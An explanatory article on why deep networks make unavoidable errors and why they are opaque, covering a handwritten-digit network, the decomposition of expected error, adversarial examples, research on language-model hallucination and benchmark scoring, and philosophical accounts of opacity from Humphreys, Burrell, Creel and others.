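# Deep Learning's Opacity and Unavoidable Errors as Seen from the Humanities and Social Sciences

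## What is a deep network, and who outside computer science studies it?

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by adjusting them to fit examples instead of writing out their rules. The resulting programs, called deep networks, are now widely used in web search, translation, face recognition, medical imaging and chatbots. Deep networks make errors, in the technical sense that some outputs differ from the recorded answer or from what turns out to be true, and no amount of training guarantees that the next output will be right. They are also opaque, meaning that people who need to know how a network reached its output often cannot find out, or cannot understand what they find. Philosophers, historians, sociologists, legal scholars and theologians study what these errors and this opacity mean for the people who rely on deep networks and for those affected by the results.

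### A network that reads digits

The mechanics are easiest to follow in a small example. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, contains a 74-line program that takes a scanned image of one handwritten digit and returns a number from 0 to 9. The course *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* introduces the same exercise to philosophy students as the "Hello World!" of deep learning, after the first program that beginners traditionally write.

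The image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0.0 (white) and 1.0 (black). These numbers feed a middle layer of 30 units. Each unit multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum z into the range between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Ink on a pixel raises the unit's value if that pixel's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The last layer has ten units, one for each digit, which do the same arithmetic on the 30 middle values. The program's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest value. Counting the constants, the network has 23,860 weights, which alone determine its answer for each image.

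At the start the program sets the weights at random, and its answers are worthless. Training improves them with the help of labels. A label is the answer recorded as correct for an example; for an image of a 6 it is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the place that stands for 6 and a 0 everywhere else. The program compares the ten scores with the label and computes the loss, a number that measures how far apart they lie. The textbook uses this formula:

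C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y − a‖²

Here n is the number of examples, y is the label and a is the list of ten scores. Suppose an image of a 6 gets a score of 0.8 for "6", 0.3 for "0" and zero for every other digit. The two differences from the label are 0.2 and 0.3. Their squares add to 0.13, and half of that, 0.065, goes into the average over all examples.

Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the slopes again, and repeats. It is usually pictured as a ball rolling down into a valley, though this valley has 23,860 dimensions. The program handles ten images per step, so 30 passes through the 50,000 training images take 150,000 steps, and no one enters a fact about loops or strokes at any point.

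The designer wants the network to get as many digits right as possible, but training lowers the loss as a stand-in for that goal. A tiny change in one weight usually leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, so that number gives training no slope to follow, while the loss changes smoothly. The designer therefore has to check separately whether the number of correct answers has risen as the loss fell.

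The check uses a test set, a collection of examples that played no part in training. The digits come from MNIST, a public collection with 60,000 training images (the program holds back 10,000 of them) and 10,000 test images, which a different group of 250 people wrote. After one pass through the training images, the network got 9,129 of the test images right. Its best result was 9,542, a little over 95 per cent. Random guessing gets about 10 per cent, and a rule based only on how dark the image is gets 22 per cent. The result also depends on settings that the designer picks before training. A middle layer of 100 units raised the score to 96.59 per cent, while a step size that was far too large left the 30-unit network no better than guessing. Results also vary between runs because each run starts from different random weights, and the good figures are the best of three runs.

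The accuracy of a test score depends on the accuracy of the test's labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten test sets were wrong. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and people checked them. Removing or correcting the bad labels did not change how the models ranked against each other, which is reassuring for someone choosing between two models. But the scores are a less reliable guide to how often one model is right, because a score of 97 per cent against partly wrong labels may be too high or too low.

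A deep network has many middle layers, each of which computes on the values of the layer before. The digit reader has only one, so it is not deep. Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing deep learning*, point out that one layer would be enough in theory if it could be as wide as needed. Stacking layers is far more efficient in practice, and researchers still lack a satisfactory explanation of why. Many favour the view that successive layers pass from simple features of the data to complex ones, in images from edges to textures to parts of objects. The terms weights, labels, loss, training and test set mean the same in a deep network as in the small one.

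A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Nobody has to write labels to train it, because the next token in an existing text serves as the label. That label records what a writer put next, whether or not the sentence was true. To produce an answer, the program draws one token at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts again, so the same question can get different answers. Developers of chatbots also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights through rewards and penalties.

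### Rules that people write and rules fitted to examples

A programmer could try to write the digit reader by hand, starting with the rule that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. But some nines have open loops or curled tails, and others look like fours. According to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, anyone who tries to make such rules precise soon gets lost in exceptions.

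Written rules of this sort would fail more often than the network does, but a reader could trace the failure. If a 9 with an open loop were classified as a 4, the reader could find the line that requires a closed loop and ask the person who wrote it, who could explain what the rule was meant to do.

The fitted rule has no such statement behind it. What counts as a 9 is defined only by several thousand images labeled 9. Proving a program correct requires a specification, and here there is only a finite set of examples. The possible inputs far outnumber any such set. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2^784 different images, a number with 237 digits. Confidence that the network will read the next 9 correctly therefore rests on how it did with earlier ones. Better engineering can make errors rarer, but it cannot supply the proof that would rule them out, and in that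 sense error is unavoidable in principle.

Opacity has the same origin. Anyone with the file can read all 23,860 weights, but nobody chose any of them for a reason. The textbook suggests that four of the middle units might each detect one part of the outline of a 0, but adds that nothing forces a trained network to work this way. The designer can explain the training procedure completely and still be unable to say why the network classified a particular 9 as a 4.

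Still, written rules are not the better choice in general, least of all where the subject is people. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, a former Google engineer who studied computer science and literature describes a choice between two inadequate kinds of model. People can write categories that are easy to read but too crude to fit, such as Facebook's set of six emotional reactions, or computers can build models from masses of data that may fit better but that people can hardly use or put into words. The essay also qualifies this contrast, because fitted models usually work within categories that somebody specified. For example, the designer of the digit reader decided that there would be ten possible answers, so it will label even a letter or an ink blot as a digit. People choose the classes, the examples and the loss, and fitting then sets the weights.

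### What the different disciplines ask

Banks have long used networks of this kind to process cheques. If a network misreads a 1 as a 7, a cheque for 100 could go through as 700.

A philosopher of science asks whether anyone had good reason to believe the output. A test score of 95 per cent is evidence about a class of cases, and whether it applies to this cheque depends on how closely the handwriting resembles that in the test set. This question is part of an older dispute over whether a long record of success is enough to justify belief in a result, or whether somebody must also understand how the result came about.

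Historians of science and scholars in science studies, a field that examines how laboratories and institutions produce knowledge, look at where the measure of success came from. US Census Bureau employees and American high school students wrote the MNIST digits. Before any training began, people chose those writers and decided to report the share of correct answers, a score that counts every misread digit the same, although on a cheque a wrong first digit costs far more than a wrong last one. The network's 95 per cent has meaning only in relation to these choices.

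Sociologists and legal scholars study the consequences of the mistake. A sociologist asks who loses the 600, whether such losses fall more heavily on people whose handwriting differs from that of clerks and pupils, and which customers have the time and standing to get the mistake corrected. A legal scholar asks who is liable, which could include the bank, the firm that sold the program and the employee who let the cheque through. The customer may also be entitled to an explanation. The network's opacity makes liability harder to settle, since fault often depends on what a person knew or could have foreseen.

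Researchers in each field need answers from the others. To decide whether the bank was careless, a court must know what the bank was justified in believing from the test score, and that depends on whose handwriting was in the test set.

### The work programme of 2023

Jan Segessenmann and colleagues wanted to give the humanities a common work programme on deep learning. Their paper, published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in December 2023, includes a technical introduction for readers without mathematics. The four authors' backgrounds span the sciences and the humanities. Segessenmann's University of Fribourg profile lists a master's degree in biomedical engineering, with a thesis in computational neuroscience, and theology studies that he began during that degree. Stadelmann is a computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences. Andrew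 Davison has doctorates in biochemistry and medieval theology. He taught at Cambridge when the paper came out and has held a chair of divinity at Oxford since 2024, according to his University of Oxford page. The McDonald Centre describes Oliver Dürr as a theologian and historian who heads a research network critical of "computer anthropologies", theories that model human beings on computers. The network's University of Fribourg page, *Contesting Computer-Anthropologies*, lists the work programme among its projects.

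The paper takes an explicitly humanist standpoint, open to religious as well as secular views. Its authors also say they are not pessimistic about technology in general. None of them has a background in law or sociology, and the paper only briefly discusses liability and the unequal distribution of harm.

The paper's stated aim is to help assess and guide the further development and use of deep learning. Segessenmann and colleagues think that the ethics of AI already gets a good deal of attention, but that the ideas of the human being on which ethical judgements rest get too little. They first explain how a network works, which errors are inevitable, how language models produce text, and what researchers still cannot explain about the method's success. In the second half, they turn to human beings. They warn against describing machines in human terms and humans in machine terms, while insisting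 that people and their tools shape one another. They then discuss the unstated assumptions in debates on AI ethics and list open questions about humans as embodied creatures, as inquirers and as morally responsible agents, including where society should use systems whose results nobody can reconstruct. They close by proposing the term "extended intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

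Segessenmann and colleagues hold that scholars in the humanities must keep a network's inherent errors in mind when they assess deep learning, because those errors may affect every model and application. There is good reason to do so, since a critic who cannot tell which mistakes come with the method will sometimes blame engineers for mistakes they could not have prevented, and may also excuse as imperfect technology a mistake that better training examples would have removed.

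The requirement matters most for questions of responsibility, where the authors return to it. They call it urgent to settle who must answer for a network, since its design cannot fully rule out unexpected and harmful outputs. The requirement matters less elsewhere. Most of what they write about confusing people with machines would hold even if networks never erred, and so would the complaint about Facebook's six emotions. They use "inevitable" for errors that are unavoidable given how networks are built at present, which leaves open how much of the error comes from the mathematics and how much from the choice of model and data.

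## Why can no trained network be guaranteed free of error?

The 2023 work programme describes Bayes error, approximation error and estimation error as inevitable, along with the mistakes that an attacker can provoke by altering an input. It adds that nobody can be certain that training has found the best weights. To tell the mathematical limits apart from the designers' choices, we need to define the total error and find a way to divide it.

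### The parts of the expected error

A rule's risk is its expected loss on a new case. This is the average loss over all the cases the rule could meet, with common cases counting for more than rare ones. For a yes-or-no question the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the share of new cases that the rule gets wrong. Write X for the input, Y for the true outcome, f for the rule, ℓ for the loss and E for the average. Then

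R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

If the inputs do not settle the outcome, even the best possible rule has some risk, written R*. This is the Bayes error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a mathematical review, traces everything above R* to three sources, which gives the formula

R(f̂) = R* + [R(f_M) − R*] + [R(f_n) − R(f_M)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)]

Here f_M is the best rule that the chosen kind of model can represent, f_n is the rule of that kind with the lowest loss on the n training examples, and f̂ is the rule that training actually produces. The brackets contain, from left to right, the approximation error, the estimation error (called "statistical error" in the review) and the optimisation error. The formula is true of every model on every task because the terms in the brackets cancel, so one cannot conclude from the formula alone that any error is unavoidable. That depends on whether each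 part can reach zero.

Suppose a forecaster has only a barometer, which is steady on half of all evenings and falling on the other half. Rain follows on 10 per cent of days after a steady reading and on 80 per cent of days after a falling one. The best rule is to predict a dry day after a steady reading and rain after a falling one. It is wrong on 10 per cent of days after a steady reading and 20 per cent after a falling one, or 15 per cent overall. No forecast from the barometer alone can do better, so this 15 per cent is the Bayes error.

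A model that must give the same forecast every day does best by always predicting "dry". That forecast is wrong on 10 per cent of days after a steady reading and 80 per cent of days after a falling one, or 45 per cent overall. This is 30 percentage points above the Bayes error, and the difference is approximation error. A century of weather records would not remove it, because the model cannot use the reading.

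A more flexible model makes a separate forecast for each reading, predicting whatever happened on most of three past days with that reading. Such a model can represent the best rule, so its approximation error is zero, but the three days may not be typical. After a steady reading, there is a 2.8 per cent chance that at least two of the three days were rainy. The model then predicts rain and errs on 90 per cent of days with a steady reading instead of 10. After a falling reading, there is a 10.4 per cent chance that at least two were dry. The model then predicts dry weather and errs on 80 per cent of days with a falling reading instead of 20. On average it errs on 19.2 per cent of days, so the estimation error is 4.2 points. With nine past days for each reading, the estimation error would be about 0.6 points.

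The rigid model is less affected by unlucky samples. When it is trained on the same six days, with ties counted as "dry", it chooses the worse forecast, "rain", in about 15 per cent of samples, which adds only 1.5 points to its error on average. Statisticians long believed that, in general, a richer model lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error unless it is trained on more examples.

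Optimisation error arises when training stops too early. Suppose the flexible model at first predicts "dry" for both readings, and its developer stops training before the forecast for a falling barometer has changed. The model then errs on 45 per cent of days, as the rigid model does, even with a century of records. Longer training would fix the flexible model, but the rigid one has to be replaced, and the error rate alone is not enough to tell which remedy is needed.

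### What lowers each part, and what does not

*Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) describes the Bayes risk as inherent to the prediction task. This is right for a fixed set of inputs, since more examples, larger networks and longer training do not reduce it. The 2023 programme gives the example of predicting how long a patient will stay in intensive care from the patient's shoe size. But people choose the inputs, and a forecaster who adds a satellite picture to the barometer has a new task with a lower Bayes risk. This part of the error therefore depends on what an institution is able and willing to measure. Usually nobody knows how large it is, because calculating it requires the true frequencies that the model is meant to estimate, so a developer who blames a model's mistakes on the randomness of the world needs separate evidence for that claim.

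Approximation error falls when the designer changes the kind of model. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". The two words before "her" and "his" are "out of" in both sentences, so such a model must treat them alike and gets at least half of the endings wrong, however much text it was trained on.

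The same paper contains a more recent case. The language model DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which are a poor basis for counting letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds one D. The 2023 programme calls approximation error inevitable because no actual network is arbitrarily complex. This means that every network is too simple for some tasks, but a given network can still be complex enough for the task at hand, as the flexible barometer model is.

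Estimation error shrinks as examples accumulate, but sometimes far too slowly to help. *Fragility and Intelligibility of Deep Learning for Libraries* (Lesk, 2020) again illustrates this with the weather. Before supercomputers, forecasters could look for the past day most like today and predict whatever followed it. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that accurate forecasts by this method would need 10^30 years of records, far longer than the age of the universe. Forecasters now calculate tomorrow's weather from the equations that govern the atmosphere, using knowledge of physics in place of the missing records.

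How many examples are enough depends on the task. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) reports that for every learning algorithm there is some distribution of cases on which its risk approaches the Bayes risk arbitrarily slowly. Anyone who promises in advance that a million examples will be enough is therefore assuming something about the task. The assumption may be sound, but it does not come from the training procedure. Giving the model unlimited flexibility would remove the approximation error, but also any control over the estimation error.

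Optimisation error usually falls with more computing time. For a deep network, there is no practical way to find the exact best weights, and since nobody knows the lowest possible loss, nobody can tell how far the trained network is from it. The 2023 programme concedes that the weights training finds are probably good enough in practice. Optimisation error can even be negative, because f_n is the best rule for the training examples, and a developer who stops training a little early sometimes gets a rule that does better on new cases.

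### When the next case is not like the others

The formula assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the training examples. Often it does not, which researchers call distribution shift. Suppose the forecaster takes the barometer and the best rule to a stormier town, where the reading falls on nine evenings out of ten but rain follows each kind of reading as often as before. The rule now errs on 19 per cent of days and is still the best available. Suppose instead that the forecaster stays and the climate changes, so that rain follows 60 per cent of steady readings. The old rule then errs on 40 per cent of days, although a new one could err on only 30 per cent. Nothing in the old records would have revealed the problem, and a test on held-out days from those records would still have shown an error rate of 15 per cent.

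In Lesk's everyday examples, a program that learned what boats look like from pictures of ocean liners may fail on canoes, and a translation program trained on engineering documents will probably do badly on theatre reviews. Developers also tend to start with clean, carefully collected examples, and the program is then used on messier ones. These failures are common but not strictly inevitable, since the training data could have included canoes. However, it cannot include examples of a change that has not happened yet.

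Small changes to an input can matter as much as large changes in the world. In October 2019 Lesk gave Google Translate a French minister's statement that the civil service would use no algorithm that could not be explained. The English translation reversed the meaning when the statement ended with a full stop, but was right without it. He found this by accident, but people also search for such changes on purpose. Inputs altered to make a network fail are called adversarial examples. Lesk describes researchers who routinely found a single pixel in a small image that, when altered, changed a classifier's answer. Others got a classifier to read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit by putting a few stickers on it.

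A low risk offers little protection against an attacker, because risk is an average over cases as they ordinarily arise and an attacker can choose the case. A network that errs on one image in a million may still fail every time if someone can find that image.

The 2023 programme states that people can construct adversarial examples for any statistical classifier. This claim is too strong. No attacker can change the answer of a model that always forecasts "dry", though it is a bad model, and a classifier that is right on every possible input has no adversarial examples. Mathematicians have proved that adversarial examples must exist, but only under assumptions about the inputs and the classifier.

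One such proof relies on the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, a large part of the space lies close to even a small region. Suppose each input is a list of 784 numbers, as long as the list for a digit image, but each number varies independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A typical input then lies at a distance of 28 from the centre, and two random inputs lie about 40 apart. If a classifier gets 1 per cent of these inputs wrong, at least 95 per cent of all inputs lie within a distance of 4 of one it gets wrong, however the errors are arranged. If the error rate falls to one in a million, at least 23 per cent of inputs still lie that close to an error.

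The proof assumes that the classifier errs somewhere and that the inputs are spread out like random noise. Handwritten digits and photographs occupy a tiny, highly structured part of the space of possible images, so the conclusion does not automatically apply to them. For some networks, engineers can even prove that no change below a stated size will alter the answer on a particular image, though this does not prove that the answer is correct. The evidence that today's image classifiers are easy to fool is therefore mainly experimental. It is robust, but it concerns the networks built so far.

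### Why language models make false statements

Fluent, plausible falsehoods, which the field calls hallucinations, have had the most attention of any language model errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with what they call a base model, a language model after the first stage of training, which fits it to a large body of text. Assume, generously, that every statement in this text is true. Now imagine a separate test with a mixture of statements, half of them drawn from the text and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns each statement a probability. If there are e plausible falsehoods, one can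 count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/e. The authors prove that

share of false output ≥ 2 × (share of mistakes in the test) − v/e − δ

where v is the number of valid statements and δ compares two totals for the statements above the threshold: the probability that the model gives them and the frequency with which the text contains them.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake in the test separately. The first is a falsehood above the threshold. The model outputs each such falsehood with probability greater than 1/e, but it makes up only 1/(2e) of the test, so its share of the output is at least twice its share of the test. The second is a true statement below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up a tenth of the text. If δ is small, about a tenth of the model's output also consists of statements below the threshold. There are only v true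 statements, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/e, so they can make up very little of that tenth and the rest must be falsehoods.

Birthdays fit this argument well. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and no pattern in the text helps a model that has not seen the date. Spelling does follow patterns, so base models rarely misspell. The estimate of how many facts a model has not seen uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample is missing. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact minimum is lower, because the theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the text grows. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 18 per cent for a hundred million training examples and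 less than 8 per cent for one million.

This argument depends almost entirely on δ being small. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the occasions when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. The usual loss for language models pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss. A model can avoid ever making a false statement, but only if its δ is large. The title of an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), correctly limits the claim to calibrated models, although readers who overlook the word "calibrated" may think it covers every language model.

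"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) therefore narrows its authors' earlier claim: falsehoods are inevitable only for base models. The paper describes a system that answers what it can look up in a question-and-answer database or compute with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system makes no false statements, which refutes the idea that producing language entails producing falsehoods. But it is of little use for most purposes, so the example leaves open how much a model would have to give up to be both broad and reliable.

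Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist after the later stages of training, which are supposed to remove them, because of the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so under this scoring it should always guess. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose deducting L points for a wrong answer and stating the deduction in the question. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50 per cent for a deduction of one point and 75 per cent for three.

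In the *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test to four models released in 2025. They then added a simple check in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the results when the question did not mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point deduction, and may be off by a point because of rounding.

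| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers. It also removed some correct answers from every model, so all four would score lower if only correct answers counted, even though they had become more reliable. When the questions stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as the years in which a particular Mexican politician was vice president, so these rates don't indicate how often models are wrong in everyday use. They show that the number of false statements depends heavily on a choice about when to abstain.

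The experiment shows that common scoring penalizes caution, but it does not measure how much of the problem in released chatbots comes from that scoring. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI when they first made the argument, and a company that dislikes what public rankings reward can train for something else. Better scoring would not remove every falsehood either. A model can be confident and wrong, and training on text that contains false statements will teach it to repeat them. Web search helps when a model lacks a fact, but not when it miscounts the letters in a word.

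### How much of the error is inevitable?

Some researchers have drawn a broader conclusion from the theory of computation. Their proofs use a method called diagonalisation, as does a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025). In principle, one can put all computer programs in a single endless list and define the correct answers so that the first program is wrong about one question, the second about another, and so on, returning to each program infinitely many times. Every possible language model, whatever its design or training, is then wrong on infinitely many questions when judged against these answers.

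Suzuki and colleagues deny that this explains any failure that users actually see. An infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability, as with questions longer than a billion characters, which no one will ever type. They prove that, with enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long questions tend to be, the probability of a false answer can be brought as close to zero as one likes, even though the number of possible false answers stays infinite. Errors that always remain possible therefore need not be common. The proof does not cover training data that differ from the real world, so it does not predict how actual products will perform.

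The 2023 programme's case for inevitability also has exceptions. It argues that Bayes error is inevitable because no practical task has a perfect correlation between input and output. In chess, however, the position and the record of earlier moves fully determine which moves are legal, so the Bayes error for that question is zero. A network that learned chess from examples may still propose an illegal move, because the other parts of the error remain, but a short conventional program can catch it. Similarly, when a network writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a separate program, the proof checker, tests whether every step follows from the ones before. If the checker works properly, it accepts no invalid proof. In both cases the guarantee comes from rules that people wrote down, and the network itself can still make mistakes.

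A trained network can be guaranteed free of error on a very small task. Noughts and crosses has only about 255,000 possible games, according to Lesk, so someone could list the best move for every position. A developer could train a network on the complete list and then test it on the same list. If it passed, there would be no new case on which it could fail. The statement that no trained network can be free of error therefore applies only to tasks with too many possible inputs to check one by one, such as reading digits.

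Networks with many more weights than training examples often do well on new cases. The classical account of estimation error has therefore also needed correcting, since it implies that such networks should fit accidental patterns in their training data and do badly on new cases. The 2023 programme's example is an image classifier with 480 million weights and 1.2 million labelled training images, though the case is less striking than it sounds because the network also learned from some 300 million unlabelled images. A common explanation for the good performance is that gradient descent tends to settle on comparatively simple functions even when the network could represent very complicated ones.

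Proofs along these lines exist for simple networks. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) covers two-layer networks that predict a number. For any precision and probability of failure chosen in advance, a wide enough network trained on enough examples has a risk within that precision of the lowest possible risk, except with the chosen probability of failure. This guarantee is fairly strong, but it concerns only the average over new cases, it does not remove the Bayes error, and it can fail if the training sample is unlucky.

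Error rates have also fallen in practice. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have dropped substantially since the early language models. DeepSeek-R1 correctly counts the letters that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted, and by November 2020 Google Translate gave the minister's sentence the same correct meaning with or without the full stop. Critics who take a particular mistake as proof of a permanent limit have often been wrong, and there is little mathematical support for their view, because the mathematics sets no minimum error rate for all networks and all tasks.

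A narrower claim still holds. If a task has more possible inputs than anyone can check, and nobody has a written rule for checking the outputs, then neither the training procedure nor a test score can guarantee that the next output will be right. This is true however small the error rate is, and even if the rate is zero but nobody can prove it.

Testing can still justify considerable confidence in a network. If it reads 10,000 fresh digits without a mistake, and the labels are right, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misreads fewer than about 3 digits in 10,000. This estimate applies only to handwriting similar to that in the test, and it does not show which digits the network will misread.

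## In what senses is a deep network opaque?

To predict which digits a network will misread, someone would have to know how it gets from an image to an answer. A network can be opaque to different people for different reasons. Suppose a clinic photographs a mole, a network gives it a score of 0.83, and the software flags it as a possible melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The patient may not even know that the clinic uses a network. The dermatologist knows, but has never seen the photographs the software firm used to train it. The firm's engineer has the photographs, the code and every weight, but still cannot say why this mole scored 0.83 when a similar one scored 0.2.

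Much of the philosophical debate about opacity starts from work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These elements are everything that bears on whether the result deserves belief.

On this definition, something is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that the word "opaque" may refer either to a property of AI systems or to the situation of the people who deal with them. For Humphreys, opacity is a relation between the two. The mole network can therefore become less opaque to the dermatologist even if its weights stay the same, because she takes a course or the firm publishes its data. It can also become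 more opaque, for instance when the engineer leaves and nobody else understands her notes.

What counts as relevant also varies from person to person. Humphreys mentions mathematical proofs, where one reader needs a certain step to accept the theorem and another finds it too trivial to matter. A patient deciding about a biopsy needs to know how often the network is right when it flags a case like hers, while an engineer looking for a fault needs to know which version of the software ran.

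The definition is also strict, because one missing element is enough to make a system opaque. By that standard a refrigerator is opaque to nearly everyone who owns one. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (large language models), uses a narrower version. He asks whether the person who has to decide, or to answer for the result, can survey the steps in time. When a reader objected that phones and refrigerators would count as opaque, he replied that it depends on the circumstances. A refrigerator's owner does not need to understand the compressor as long as a repairer does. In the clinic the dermatologist signs the referral, so her ignorance matters more than the receptionist's.

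Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity. He calls a process essentially opaque to someone who, by nature, could not know all of its relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because their steps are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed cannot be the obstacle, since even a trivial program runs too fast to follow, and a programmer can read its log afterwards. Length is a worse problem, because if scoring one photograph takes 4 billion multiplications, a person doing one per second without sleeping would need about 127 years. Someone who finished would know that every multiplication was right, but not how the multiplications together produce the score.

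### What disclosure, training and research can remove

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in the algorithms behind spam filters, credit scores and search engines. First, firms and states keep some of these algorithms secret. Second, most people lack the technical training to read code. Third, even someone with full access and training faces a mismatch between mathematics that optimises over many dimensions at once and the way people reason and attach meaning. Schliesser, in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, finds it a little annoying that Burrell never defines opacity, and treats the mismatch as a variant of what Humphreys had described.

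Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and asks what skilled people still cannot see. She distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm (the general rule by which a program turns inputs into outputs) from knowledge of how the code carries it out and knowledge of a particular run, including the hardware and the data. People can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute and had two standard software packages for computing it. Their field had not noticed coding errors in these packages until the cosmologists compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody would find that fault by studying the algorithm or the code. With a deep network, people mostly lack knowledge of the algorithm, which here means the rule that training has produced.

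Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, grades models by how accessible they are. A model is tractable if someone could in principle calculate its operations, which is true of every program. It is intelligible if a person can inspect its workings piece by piece, and fathomable if a person can take in the whole at once. Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so each input's contribution does not depend on the others. Deep networks are not linear, and he considers them only tractable.

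The table applies the three schemes to the mole network, on the assumption that it has 25 million weights.

| Distinction | In the clinic | What could remove the opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (Burrell) | The firm does not reveal its training photographs or the score above which it flags a mole | Disclosure |
| Lack of training (Burrell) | The dermatologist receives the technical file and cannot read it | Training, or advice from someone who has it |
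| Mismatch (Burrell) | The engineer cannot put the joint effect of 25 million weights into medical terms | Research, or a simpler model |
| Algorithm (Creel) | Nobody knows whether the score depends on the mole's ragged edge or on the ruler next to it | Research |
| Code (Creel) | A software library blurs the edge when it shrinks the photograph | Disclosure of the code to someone trained to check it |
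| Run (Creel) | Nobody outside the firm knows which version of the network scored the photograph | Record-keeping and disclosure |
| Tractable (Zerilli) | The firm can recompute the 0.83 from the weights, but the clinic cannot | Disclosure |
| Intelligible (Zerilli) | Nobody can say what one patch of the photograph adds to the score | Research in part, or a linear model |
| Fathomable (Zerilli) | Nobody can take in the whole model | Only a far smaller model |

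A law that forced the firm to publish its weights would help an outside auditor but not the engineer. Disclosure can still help a great deal even if nobody understands the weights. If the firm reveals that nearly all its training photographs show pale skin, the dermatologist has good reason to distrust the score on dark skin. Burrell did not expect a single remedy to work, and in a passage quoted by the website DataEthics she calls for a combination of audits, regulation, more transparent alternatives and education, with the mix depending on the application. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, likewise argue that the best strategy for making a system transparent varies.

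### Which property of a network makes it opaque?

Burrell's mismatch would remain even after disclosure and training, and a remedy for it depends on its cause. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard 2024) examines five properties that various writers have blamed. Deep networks are large and nonlinear. They are also continuous, which means that their units can pass on values such as 0.37, not just yes or no. They are instrumental, which means that they compute with intermediate values that have no defined meaning. Finally, they are trained incrementally, one batch at a time, so the order of the batches can affect the result.

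Søgaard also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who have inspected it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its weights came from the training data. Doctors give both kinds of explanation for a diagnosis, either pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier cancer patients.

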